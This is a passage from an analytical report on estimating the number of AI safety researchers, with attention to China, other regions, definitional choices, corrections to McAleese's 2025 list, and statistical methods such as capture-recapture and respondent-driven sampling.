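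Some evidence suggests that 5 to 10 is too low for the biggest companies. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. A department at a company that large would normally have more than ten people. However, ByteDance could have formed it from existing staff, and many of them may deal with illegal content. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are also among the ten companies with the most articles in ETO's data, with 162, 125 and 76 over six years. This evidence is weaker because ETO uses a broad definition and credits a company for an article with just one co-author from that company.

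Published safety test results are of little help in finding safety researchers in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies, as reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by the day of release. For 813 models, the firm found no safety disclosure at all.

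The companies may still have tested those models in private. The American think tank SCSP (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results. A count based on published results would therefore miss DeepSeek's testers.

The estimate could also soon be out of date. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor issue. If companies respond by hiring, a figure from November 2026 may be too low by the middle of 2027.

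### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Someone who searches Chinese websites for AI *anquan* will find research on models that deceive their users, but also work on data theft and political content. The table uses four imaginary jobs to compare the Chinese term with the rules Concordia AI set out in 2024.

| Job | Usual English term | Is it AI *anquan*? | Within Concordia AI's scope? |
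|---|---|---|---|
| Tests whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| Tests whether a disguised request can get past a model's safeguards | Safety or security | Yes | Yes |
| Protects a model's weights from theft | Security | Yes | No |
| Checks a chatbot's answers for banned political statements | Censorship | Yes | Probably not |

Many people may do the last job. SCSP argues that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future catastrophe than about breaking today's rules, especially those on politically sensitive content, because a violation can threaten their business. The government's priorities are similar. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk in September 2026, political security came first, including the danger that a fake video of a senior leader might cause unrest. HRIC (2026), a human rights group,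 cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". Always translating it as "safety" would add censors and network engineers to a count of AI safety researchers, while always translating it as "security" would leave out alignment researchers. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear, as does Ding in *ChinAI #343*, a newsletter of translations from Chinese. This is honest about the ambiguity, but the person counting still has to decide whom to include.

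Someone who can read the original can often tell from context what *anquan* means. A research newsletter from a Tsinghua institute, IIIS (2026), lists AI *anquan* under artificial intelligence and computer *anquan* under computer science, which suggests its researchers see them as separate subjects. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety and security governance, contrasts AI *anquan* with traditional network and data security. It describes the risks of AI as more varied and the defences against them as still exploratory. A keyword search would miss these distinctions.

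Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. A team in Shanghai that trains a model to respect both human life and the authority of the Communist Party might consider all of that safety work. Anyone comparing it with a team in London has to decide how much of that work to count.

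### Careers in universities, with little charitable money

Much of the AI safety field in the United States came from non-profits, where a few people with an unpopular idea could persuade one rich donor to support them for years. China doesn't have that kind of non-profit sector. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the equivalent work there is done in universities. That may have helped the subject become academically respectable sooner, but it makes the researchers harder to find, since lists of organisations tend to miss university groups.

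The effect on a count can be large. For example, a list might find 90% of the safety researchers who work outside universities but only 20% of those who work at them. If two countries each have 100 safety researchers, with 30 at universities in the first and 70 in the second, the list would find 69 people in the first country and 41 in the second. The second country's field would seem about 40% smaller.

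Nick Corvino, who has written about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argued in an October 2026 essay that China lacks independent researchers because it has little philanthropy for this work and few established full-time jobs outside large institutions. According to EconoTimes's summary of the essay, Corvino said independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Donors gave Chinese charities 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the published figures don't show how much of that, if any, reached AI safety.

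Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations requires a foreign non-profit to either register an office in the country or run temporary activities through a Chinese partner, with the money passing through the partner's bank account. A non-profit that does neither can't pay someone else to act for it. It could therefore be hard to give a researcher in Beijing the kind of grant that would let one in Berkeley leave a university and start an organisation.

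Grant records are a poor way to find safety researchers in China, because someone there who might have lived on grants in the United States is more likely to remain a professor, join a company or sell safety services.

### Separate websites, and the difficulty of surveys

Chinese researchers also discuss safety on sites that the organisers of English-language surveys seldom use. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the risks of advanced AI. Within a day, the popular WeChat account AI Era had posted a faithful summary in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Someone could follow the Western debate closely through such summaries without visiting LessWrong, and so never see a survey link posted there.

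Official warnings can reach a much larger audience. In March 2026 China's Ministry of State Security issued advice on OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf. The topic passed one million views on the Chinese social network RedNote, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Most of those readers were surely users rather than researchers, but a researcher who studies attacks on agents would have had good reason to join the Chinese-language discussion there.

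English-language newsletters such as China AI Bulletin help readers find groups that a web search would miss by summarising government filings, standards, company releases and technical papers. However, their editors choose what to include, and editors looking for important developments have little reason to mention a doctoral student with one modest paper.

Surveying people in China about AI risk is possible. In April 2024, Corvino and others surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Nick Corvino*. Safety researchers are harder to survey than students at two campuses because they are scattered across universities, companies and state bodies.

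A foreign non-profit running such a survey might also need a Chinese partner, if the authorities treated the survey as an activity under the law on overseas organisations. Even if it had one, employees of a company that keeps its test results private, or officials at a security ministry, might be reluctant to describe their work to a foreign charity. A Chinese university or local group would probably get more replies. CMLKevin and Sun's community could be a good place to start because it includes company employees, but a survey of its members would over-represent people who had sought out a safety course.

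### Nationality, workplace and employer

"Chinese researcher" can mean a Chinese citizen or someone who works in China or for a Chinese organisation. Few counts include a definition of the term, and different definitions can give the same total while including different people, as in this example of four imaginary people.

| Researcher | Chinese citizen | Works in China | Employer is Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
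| A doctoral student from Wuhan at Stanford | Yes | No | No |
| A Chinese engineer at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing | Yes | Yes | No |
| An American at ByteDance in California | No | No | Yes |
| A Canadian professor at Tsinghua | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

Every column adds up to two, but the pair of people is different in each. ETO's figures depend on the organisation the author lists in the article. If the student from Wuhan moved to Tsinghua, the papers written at Stanford would still count for the United States, and later ones would count for China.

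Some research groups span countries, so Concordia AI's 2024 list of 11 key groups is not quite a list of groups in China. It included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers in the United States. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of where the groups were.

The distinction between citizenship and place of work also matters to policy. A government that wants to know how many people it could recruit for a national institute may care about citizenship, while a funder who wants to support research in China needs to know who works there. A survey on an English-language forum could reach many Chinese citizens in California and hardly anyone in Beijing. Reporting all the respondents from both places as "Chinese" would make the survey's coverage of China look much better than it was.

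Data on AI researchers in general doesn't show how many of them work on safety. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, describes a study of the whole AI field by the think tank Carnegie China, which found that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. But if, for example, 1% of China's researchers worked on safety and 3% of America's did, the United States would still have more safety researchers.

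### India, Japan, South Korea and Europe

ETO's data also provide a rough comparison for other countries. The "most cited" column covers the top 10% of articles from each year, so older articles have no advantage.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Among the most cited | Share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
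| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 99 or fewer | 9% or less |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 100 | 10% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 99 or fewer | 11% or less |
| South Korea | 931 or fewer | Not listed | 99 | 11% or more |

Some figures for France, Japan and South Korea are upper limits because ETO lists only the top ten countries in each category. South Korea is in the top ten for highly cited articles but not for all articles, so its total can't be higher than Japan's 931. France and Japan are in the top ten for all articles but not for highly cited ones, so the limits apply to their highly cited counts.

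India's output grew the most, rising 1,481% from 2019 to 2024, or almost 16-fold. If that growth was steady, India went from about 65 articles a year to about 1,000, which would put it well ahead of Germany by 2024. A count that relied on organisations or professors already known in 2019 would miss most of the people behind this growth.

It is much less clear how many of these researchers a narrower definition would include. Under ETO's definition, a paper on how a crop-disease program reaches its diagnosis could count as safety research. Some authors may also have written only one safety paper, as part of a degree. Among the Indian articles, 4% are among the most cited, compared with 14% of the Chinese ones. That could reflect lower quality, but researchers also tend to cite people they know, so good work by a group with few foreign contacts may go unnoticed.

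Language probably explains little of India's absence from lists of AI safety organisations, because Indian scientists normally publish in English. A professor in Chennai may read English easily but have no reason to visit LessWrong. Translating a survey wouldn't reach that professor, but emailing researchers who have recently published papers might.

Japan and South Korea may be more like China, since researchers there can publish in English and still discuss standards, regulation and company practice in their own language. ETO's method would then capture their technical papers but miss much of their governance work. The same is true of parts of Europe. A machine learning researcher in Munich will almost certainly publish in English, but a lawyer in Paris who studies liability for AI accidents may write mainly in French for French courts and officials. English-only counts can therefore make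 a country's field look more technical than it is.

Researchers at German companies are also easy to overlook. Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, has 93 articles in ETO's data, more than Nvidia. Many of its researchers probably work on making AI reliable in vehicles and factories and may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers, so even a survey in German could miss them.

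### Latin America and Africa

No country in Latin America or Africa is among ETO's ten largest producers of AI safety articles, so each has at most 931 articles and could have far fewer. At least two in five of the articles ETO counts have no recorded author in those ten countries. Some of these come from smaller producers, and others lack information on where their authors work. ETO's country table doesn't show how many belong to each group.

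The missing information could affect poorer regions more if their journals supply less complete data. A researcher in Nairobi whose article has no recorded affiliation would appear in the world total but not in Kenya's. Someone in Bogotá who writes in Spanish might still be counted, since many Spanish-language journals print an English abstract, which is enough to pass ETO's language test. A policy report for the Colombian government would be less likely to have an English abstract.

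Surveys in English can make the problem look smaller than it is, because they get some replies from these regions. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 700 are in English-speaking countries and 300 are elsewhere. If 20% of the first group and 3% of the second answer a survey, it receives 140 replies from English-speaking countries and nine from elsewhere. People outside English-speaking countries would then make up 6% of the replies but 30% of the field.

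Giving those nine replies more weight would correct their share of the total. But people who found and completed an English survey probably have more contact with American and British researchers than their colleagues do, so they represent those colleagues poorly.

Remote programmes such as SPAR have started to reach people outside the English-speaking countries, and their application records could help find researchers who don't appear on any organisation list. But these researchers would mostly be people who wanted to join an international programme and felt able to work in it. A lecturer in Dakar who tests medical AI in French, with a full teaching load and no plans to change career, would be much less likely to apply.

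## How much do the definitions change the results, and can the missing people be estimated?

The first version of McAleese's 2025 list had 1,109 full-time equivalents (FTE). Two corrections and three decisions about whom to include reduce that to about 860. The table starts from the first version because the non-technical rows in the post still match it.

| Step | Change in FTE | Total | Correction or choice? |
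|---|---|---|---|
| First version | | 1,109 | |
| Add up the technical rows again | +4 | 1,113 | Correction |
| Replace the two rows for Apart Research (10 and 40) with one of 30 | −20 | 1,093 | Correction |
| Remove organisations labelled "advocacy" | −79 | 1,014 | Choice |
| Remove the UK, EU and US government bodies | −135 | 879 | Choice |
| Count a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre | −19 | 860 | Depends on the list's scope |

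The rows of the first technical table add up to 624 active FTE, although the printed total was 620. Replacing the two old Apart rows with a single row of 30 gives the 604 now in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The 30 is a new guess. If only one of the old rows was right, the total at that step would be 1,073 or 1,103, depending on which one.

A research-only count has to leave out campaigners, but the "advocacy" label is a crude way to find them. Excluding every organisation with that label removes the AI Futures Project, which is known for its forecasts, and keeps any lobbyists who work at organisations with a different label. Excluding government bodies is harder to defend, since many of their staff are employed to test models, though it would suit someone who wants to know how many people work outside government.

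McAleese told one reader that the list covers organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it. If so, reducing the Leverhulme centre's count is a correction, because most of the centre works on other subjects. The centre could keep most of its 25 FTE in the count under a definition that includes AI ethics.

The two corrections together change the total by 1.4%, and the other three steps change it by a further 21%. Those three steps also raise the technical share of the list from 55% to 64%.

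Adding people who seem to be missing has a larger effect. The next table starts again from 1,093 and uses the later or fuller figures from earlier sections.

| Replacement | Change |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: 100 technical staff instead of 50 | +50 |
| American government centre: about 30 staff instead of 10 | +20 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI: Olson's 373 instead of 105 | +268 |
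| China: 90 to 135 people instead of 45 | +45 to +90 |
| Technical researchers at no listed organisation, at their 2022 share | +245 |
| **New total** | **about 1,720 to 1,770** |

This total is rough because it mixes headcounts with full-time equivalents and 2025 figures with 2026 figures, and the last two replacements could both count the same professor in Beijing. Still, the same list can give totals from 860 to about 1,750, without counting research on ethics or reliability.

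### How uneven coverage distorts shares

An incomplete count can still give the right proportions if it misses everyone equally. Suppose that group A is a fraction p of the field, and that a count finds a fraction a of group A and a fraction b of everyone else. Then:

measured share of group A = ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p))

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 250 belong to group A. A count that includes 10% of group A and 60% of everyone else would have 25 people from group A and 450 from outside it. Group A would make up 5.3% of the count, compared with 25% of the field.

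Only the ratio of a to b affects the share. If the counter worked half as hard and found 5% and 30%, the result would still be 5.3%. Anyone who can estimate that ratio, r = a ÷ b, can work back from the measured share s:

true share = s ÷ (s + r(1 − s))

Chinese organisations have about 4% of the FTE on the 2025 list. How far this is from the true share depends on how likely the list is to include someone in China compared with someone elsewhere.

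| Chance of inclusion in China, relative to elsewhere | True Chinese share |
|---|---|
| The same | 4% |
| Half | 8% |
| A third | 11% |
| A fifth | 17% |

The list includes 45 people in China, and the previous section estimated the actual number at 90 to 135. The two ends of that range correspond to the rows for a half and a third. Nobody has directly measured the ratio of listed people to actual people.

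Gender shares can be wrong even if a count is equally likely to include men and women who do the same job. Suppose a field has 600 technical researchers, of whom 20% are women, and 400 governance researchers, of whom 50% are women. Women are 32% of the field. A count that includes 60% of the technical researchers and 20% of the governance researchers would put women's share at about 25%.

The share of Wikipedia editors who are women is one example of an estimate that researchers later corrected. In 2008 a notice on the site invited visitors to take a survey, and women made up 12.7% of the editors who replied. The figure became well known, and the Wikimedia Foundation set a goal of 25%. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) checked the survey using the answers of ordinary readers, who had taken it too. Women made up 39.9% of the American readers who replied, but 49.0%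 of American readers in a nationally representative phone survey a few weeks later.

By the formula above, women who read Wikipedia were about 0.69 times as likely as men to take the survey. Applying that ratio to American editors raises the share of women from 17.8% to about 24%. Hill and Shaw's statistical model, which also allowed for age, education and family circumstances, gave 22.7% for American editors and 16.1% for editors worldwide.

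The correction assumes that editors and readers decide whether to answer in the same way, an assumption Hill and Shaw couldn't test. The correction may fail outside the United States. Russian speakers made up 24.3% of all respondents, although the Russian Wikipedia had only 2.5% of the readership, and the survey's organisers couldn't explain why.

An AI safety survey could use the same method if its organisers also sent the questionnaire to a wider group whose make-up they knew, such as all the authors at a machine learning conference. If they surveyed only safety researchers, they would have nothing to compare the respondents with.

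### Why a larger sample from the same frame doesn't help

If the 475 people in the invented field were survey respondents, the usual formula would give the 5.3% a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. In a field ten times as large, with the same coverage, 4,750 people would reply and the margin would shrink to 0.6 points. The estimate would still be about 20 points below the true share of 25%, but the organisers would be more confident in it.

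The statistician Xiao-Li Meng called this the Big Data Paradox. Meng's formula separates the causes of the error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answers, σ is the standard deviation of the characteristic in the population, and ρ is the correlation between having the characteristic and answering. In the invented field, f is 0.475, σ is 0.433 and ρ is −0.434. The error is about −0.197, which is the 5.3% among those who answer minus the 25% in the population.

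The number of respondents affects this error only through f. To keep the error small, a survey has to reach nearly everyone or bring ρ close to zero, as random sampling does. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a 2024 US election poll, shows that if f and ρ stay the same, the gap between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of respondents.

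The effect can be large. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a survey of American Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated how many adults had received a vaccine. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India, one with typically 25,000 respondents and the other with 2,700. The average error was 37% in the larger survey and 14% in the smaller one.

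*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American study, objects that Meng's framework leaves out every kind of survey error except sampling bias. It adds that no single number can show whether a survey suits a particular purpose, such as following a trend. For example, a list that finds 40% of AI safety researchers every year gives the right growth rate even though its total is too low. McAleese's lists can't reliably measure growth, because the 2025 search included kinds of organisation that the 2022 search left out.

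For the same reason, another 500 replies from LessWrong readers would add to what is known about those readers, but 50 replies from randomly chosen safety-paper authors would probably be more useful for learning about the rest of the field.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists have long used it to count fish and birds. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes later uses, such as estimating how many homeless people live in a city and how many people from minority groups a census missed.

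A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If 10% of the next catch have a mark, then the first catch was probably about 10% of all the fish in the lake. With two lists of people, a name on both takes the place of a marked fish:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

N is the size of the population, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of people on both.

Suppose one list has 600 safety researchers from organisations' staff pages, and another has 1,500 authors of safety papers. If 150 people are on both, the staff pages include 10% of the authors. If they also include 10% of everyone else in the field, the field has 600 × 1,500 ÷ 150 = 6,000 people. The two lists together contain 1,950 different people, so 4,050 are on neither.

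A slightly adjusted formula works better when the overlap is small. It appears in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used two databases to estimate the total number of such infections:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of 5,973 for the invented lists, with a standard 95% range of about 5,200 to 6,750. The range accounts only for chance, not for faults in the lists.

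Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this kind for AI safety researchers. McAleese's list can't be used to make one as it stands, because it has staff numbers but no names to match with another list. Among recent conference safety papers, 16% have a link to a safety organisation, but that is a share of papers rather than people. Dividing the 604 technical FTE by 0.16 gives almost 3,800, which therefore means very little as an estimate of the number of researchers.

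### What can go wrong with the estimate

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in Gaza, sets out the classic assumptions. Nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists. Everyone has the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list. Appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other, and people are matched between the lists without error.

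AI safety would probably violate all of these. The table uses the same two lists of 600 and 1,500 names to show how much several of the problems could matter.

| Problem | Names on both lists | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The same people are easy to find on both lists | 290 | 3,100 | 6,000 |
| The counter misses 30 matches | 120 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| The counter makes 30 false matches | 180 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
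| 300 of the authors aren't safety researchers | 150 | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Another 1,000 people can't appear on either list | 150 | 6,000 | 7,000 |

#### Related lists

In the case with 290 names on both lists, 1,500 of the 6,000 researchers are well connected. The staff pages include 30% of them and the author list 60%, so 270 are on both. Of the other 4,500, who are less visible, one in 30 is on a staff page and two in 15 are on the author list, so only 20 are on both. The lists are as long as before, but the estimate is about half the true number.

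If the counter could separate the two groups and apply the formula to each, the estimates would be 1,500 and 4,500, and the total would be right. Nobody has data on which researchers are well connected, but separate estimates for universities, companies and countries would remove some of the error.

Medical researchers often face this problem. Many French studies compare hospital records with notifications of infectious diseases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who record the diagnosis in hospital are often the ones who send the notification. A case in one database is therefore more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimate too low. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* suggests that outreach workers counting homeless teenagers may have gone to the same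 familiar places both times, despite strict instructions. Someone who compiled two lists of safety researchers from websites they already read would make much the same mistake.

Lists can also have too little overlap. Suppose a company names its safety staff on its website but won't let them publish. Those people are on the staff list but can't be on the author list, which pushes the estimate up. A count of AI safety researchers could have both problems at once, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that nobody can directly test whether two lists are independent or whether everyone on them had an equal chance of inclusion.

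#### Names and dates

Matching names is difficult. In *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, which estimated deaths in nine communities in Yemen, many people shared the same names, and relatives or neighbours misremembered other names. Each missed match makes one person look like two and raises the estimate, while each false match lowers it.

The names of safety researchers from China would cause similar difficulties. Many look identical in Latin letters, and some researchers put their family name first on one paper and last on another. If missed matches were more common for these researchers, the method would overestimate the number of Chinese researchers in particular. Email addresses and lists of previous papers can help tell people apart.

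A count can include the same person twice, even when the lists behind it are short. A reader commenting on McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, found that one of the five people on the Leverhulme Centre's relevant page was already counted at another Cambridge centre.

The lists should also cover the same period. Someone who left the field in 2024 could be on a 2023 staff list but not on a 2026 author list, so the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Short fellowships make this a real problem in counting AI safety researchers.

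#### People on neither list

No calculation can count people who have no chance of appearing on either list. A government scientist who runs classified tests, for example, may have no public staff page and no papers. If the field had 1,000 more such people, the data would be the same and the estimate would still be 6,000.

The method therefore estimates the population that the lists could have reached, which may differ from the population someone wants to count. Two studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, show how large the difference can be. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2017) collected more than 85,000 survey responses from 40,000 workers over 28 months and estimated that the site had more than 100,000 workers. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) also used capture–recapture, but estimated that a typical research laboratory could reach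 7,300 active workers. Both estimates could be right because they describe different populations. Stewart and colleagues also estimated that half the workers left and were replaced within about seven months, so the result also depends on how long a study runs.

### Counting Iran's doctors with three lists

A third list lets the counter check whether some pairs of lists are related. *Estimate General Practitioners Active Supply in Iran* (Shokri, Akbari-Sari and colleagues, 2019) used three lists to count a skilled workforce. Iran's medical council had about 80,000 registered general practitioners, but many had emigrated, retired or changed jobs. Shokri's team instead used a survey of hospitals (6,986 doctors), the health ministry's staff database (16,381) and a list of private offices (8,837). They matched doctors by their medical council code, which avoided most of the problems of matching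 by name.

The team found 27,048 different doctors and estimated that Iran had 53,630 in active practice, with a 95% range of 51,578 to 55,899. They tried eight models with different assumptions about which lists were related, and the estimates varied much more widely across these models, from about 41,000 to 64,000.

The chosen model allowed for a relationship between every pair of lists. It fitted the data far better than the simpler models, which is a good reason to reject them. But it has seven adjustable numbers and was fitted to only seven observed counts, so it would fit almost any data, and its close fit is not evidence that the estimate of 53,630 is right.

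The published figures are also inconsistent. The estimate includes 21,429 doctors who were on none of the lists, which leaves 32,201 who were on at least one. That is almost exactly the combined length of the three lists, so the team may not have removed the duplicates. Adding the missing doctors to the 27,048 would give about 48,500, though fitting the model to different counts would probably also change the number of missing doctors.

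An AI safety count could use three lists, drawn from staff pages, safety papers, and fellowship participants and mentors. It would have no identifier like a medical council code for matching people across the lists. Whoever does the count should publish the results of every plausible model, since the choice of model could easily affect the estimate more than chance does.

### Finding people through their colleagues

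Respondent-driven sampling is a kind of snowball survey in which participants also report how many other members of the population they know. Someone with 300 contacts is more likely to get a referral than someone with 30, and the analysis corrects for that. *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2004) shows that, in theory, the choice of first participants stops mattering as the sample grows.

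*Changing the Beat* (Jeffri, 2003) combined this method with capture–recapture to count jazz musicians in American cities. Like AI safety researchers, jazz musicians had no occupational code of their own. Many worked part time, and many didn't belong to the musicians' union, which had the best list.

The New York calculation had three steps:

1. The union had 10,499 members in the area. In a random sample of them, 70.1% played jazz, which gave about 7,360 union jazz musicians.
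2. The referral survey provided an estimate of how many jazz musicians belonged to the union. Union members knew 298 other musicians on average and non-members 175. Among the people whom union members referred, 51.2% were non-members, and among those whom non-members referred, 25.2% were union members. Correcting for the difference in contacts gave a union share of 22.3%.
3. If 7,360 people were 22.3% of the total, New York had about 33,000 jazz musicians.

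The formula in the second step is:

union share = (0.252 × 175.2) ÷ (0.252 × 175.2 + 0.512 × 298.2)

With these rounded inputs it gives 22.4%, which makes little difference.

The same method gave 18,733 jazz musicians in the San Francisco area and 1,723 in New Orleans. The union list covered about 22% of jazz musicians in New York, 8% in San Francisco and 51% in New Orleans. Relying on union lists would have made New York's total almost five times San Francisco's, when New York's total was less than twice as large.

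The union lists also gave a different picture of who the musicians were.

| | Union sample | Referral sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52 | 43 |
| Women | 15.6% | Almost 20% |
| Black musicians, New York | 17.3% | 32.8% |
| Black musicians, San Francisco | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Black musicians, New Orleans | 25.4% | 23.1% |
| Has health cover | 88% | 43.1% |

The health coverage figures come from Teachers College, where Jeffri worked. Anyone who used the union list to decide whether jazz musicians needed help with medical bills would have missed most of the problem.

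The referral results also have faults. Jeffri thought the high share of women in the New York sample might reflect more enthusiastic recruiting by women there. Detroit produced too few usable responses to report. New Orleans had too few documented referrals to correct for people's contacts, so the calculation used the raw union share. The San Francisco total comes from dividing by a small union share, so a small change in that share shifts the total a lot. If union members made up 10% of jazz musicians there instead of 8%, the total would fall from 18,733 to about 15,000.

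The count was also deliberately broad, since anyone who said they ever played or sang jazz could take part. The headcount of 33,000 includes people who played at a friend's wedding once a year. An AI safety survey that asked "Do you ever work on AI safety?" would have the same defect.

Respondent-driven sampling could suit AI safety because researchers tend to know each other, and a professor who has never visited LessWrong might answer an email from a colleague. Its main weakness, as with other snowball surveys, is that a chain started in Berkeley might never reach Tianjin or a government laboratory. Starting separate chains in China, in companies and in university departments would help, but researchers would still have to be willing to name their colleagues.

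#### Asking outsiders whom they know

The network scale-up method estimates the size of a hidden group without having to reach its members. Researchers ask each person in a random sample of a larger population how many people they know, and how many of those belong to the hidden group. These surveys have been used to study heroin users, among other groups. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) proposes a new estimator for this kind of survey.

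Suppose that 50,000 people have recently published at machine learning conferences, and that 500 randomly chosen authors each know 80 of the others, for a total of 40,000 acquaintances. If 1,200 of those acquaintances work on safety, the share is 3%, which gives an estimate of 1,500 safety researchers among the 50,000.

This could count company employees who aren't allowed to answer surveys and people who avoid the label, if the question describes the work instead of calling it AI safety. But people don't always know what their acquaintances work on, especially when the work is confidential. If the 500 authors recognised only half of the safety researchers they knew, the estimate would be half what it should be. A survey of machine learning authors would also provide almost no information about lawyers and policy researchers, who would need a separate survey.

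### What a count should report

The corrections at the start of this section were possible because McAleese published every row of the list. With only the total of 1,100, readers could not have found the duplicate for Apart Research or removed the campaigners. The table shows what a full description of that count might look like.

| Item | The 2025 organisation list |
|---|---|
| Definition | Organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it; no written rule for doubtful cases |
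| Unit | FTE |
| Date | September 2025 |
| Sampling frame | Organisations that turned up in web searches, plus data from MATS |
| Known gaps | Academics who don't use the label, part-time safety staff at companies, many Chinese groups, people with no organisation |
| Narrow result | 556 FTE: technical organisations, without the three that mainly train or host researchers |
| Broad result | 1,093 FTE: every active organisation on the list |

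The definition should come with examples of doubtful cases and a rule for deciding them. CSET does this well in its count of American AI developers, and also states its data source and the months covered. For AI safety, the most useful examples would be a fairness researcher, an engineer who maintains misuse filters and an official who enforces a law on AI.

A count should give both headcount and FTE where it can. If it mixes them, as the estimate of about 1,750 does, readers need to know which rows use which unit. Every row should also refer to the same date.

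Naming the groups that may be missing and roughly estimating the size of each, even with a very wide range, is more useful than saying "some people may be missing." Where there is no basis for an estimate, it is better to say so. Bringing back the lower and upper bounds from McAleese's 2022 count would also help. Whoever does the count should also keep a private list of names, so that they can remove duplicates and compare it with other lists later.

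Narrow and broad results are most useful when the counter has searched separately for the people only the broad definition includes. The table's broad total of 1,093 includes governance and advocacy as well as technical work, but it comes from a search for AI safety organisations, which would have missed most departments that study fairness or reliability. Relabelling the existing rows can't add the people in those departments, so counting them requires a new search, probably one that starts from papers instead of organisations.
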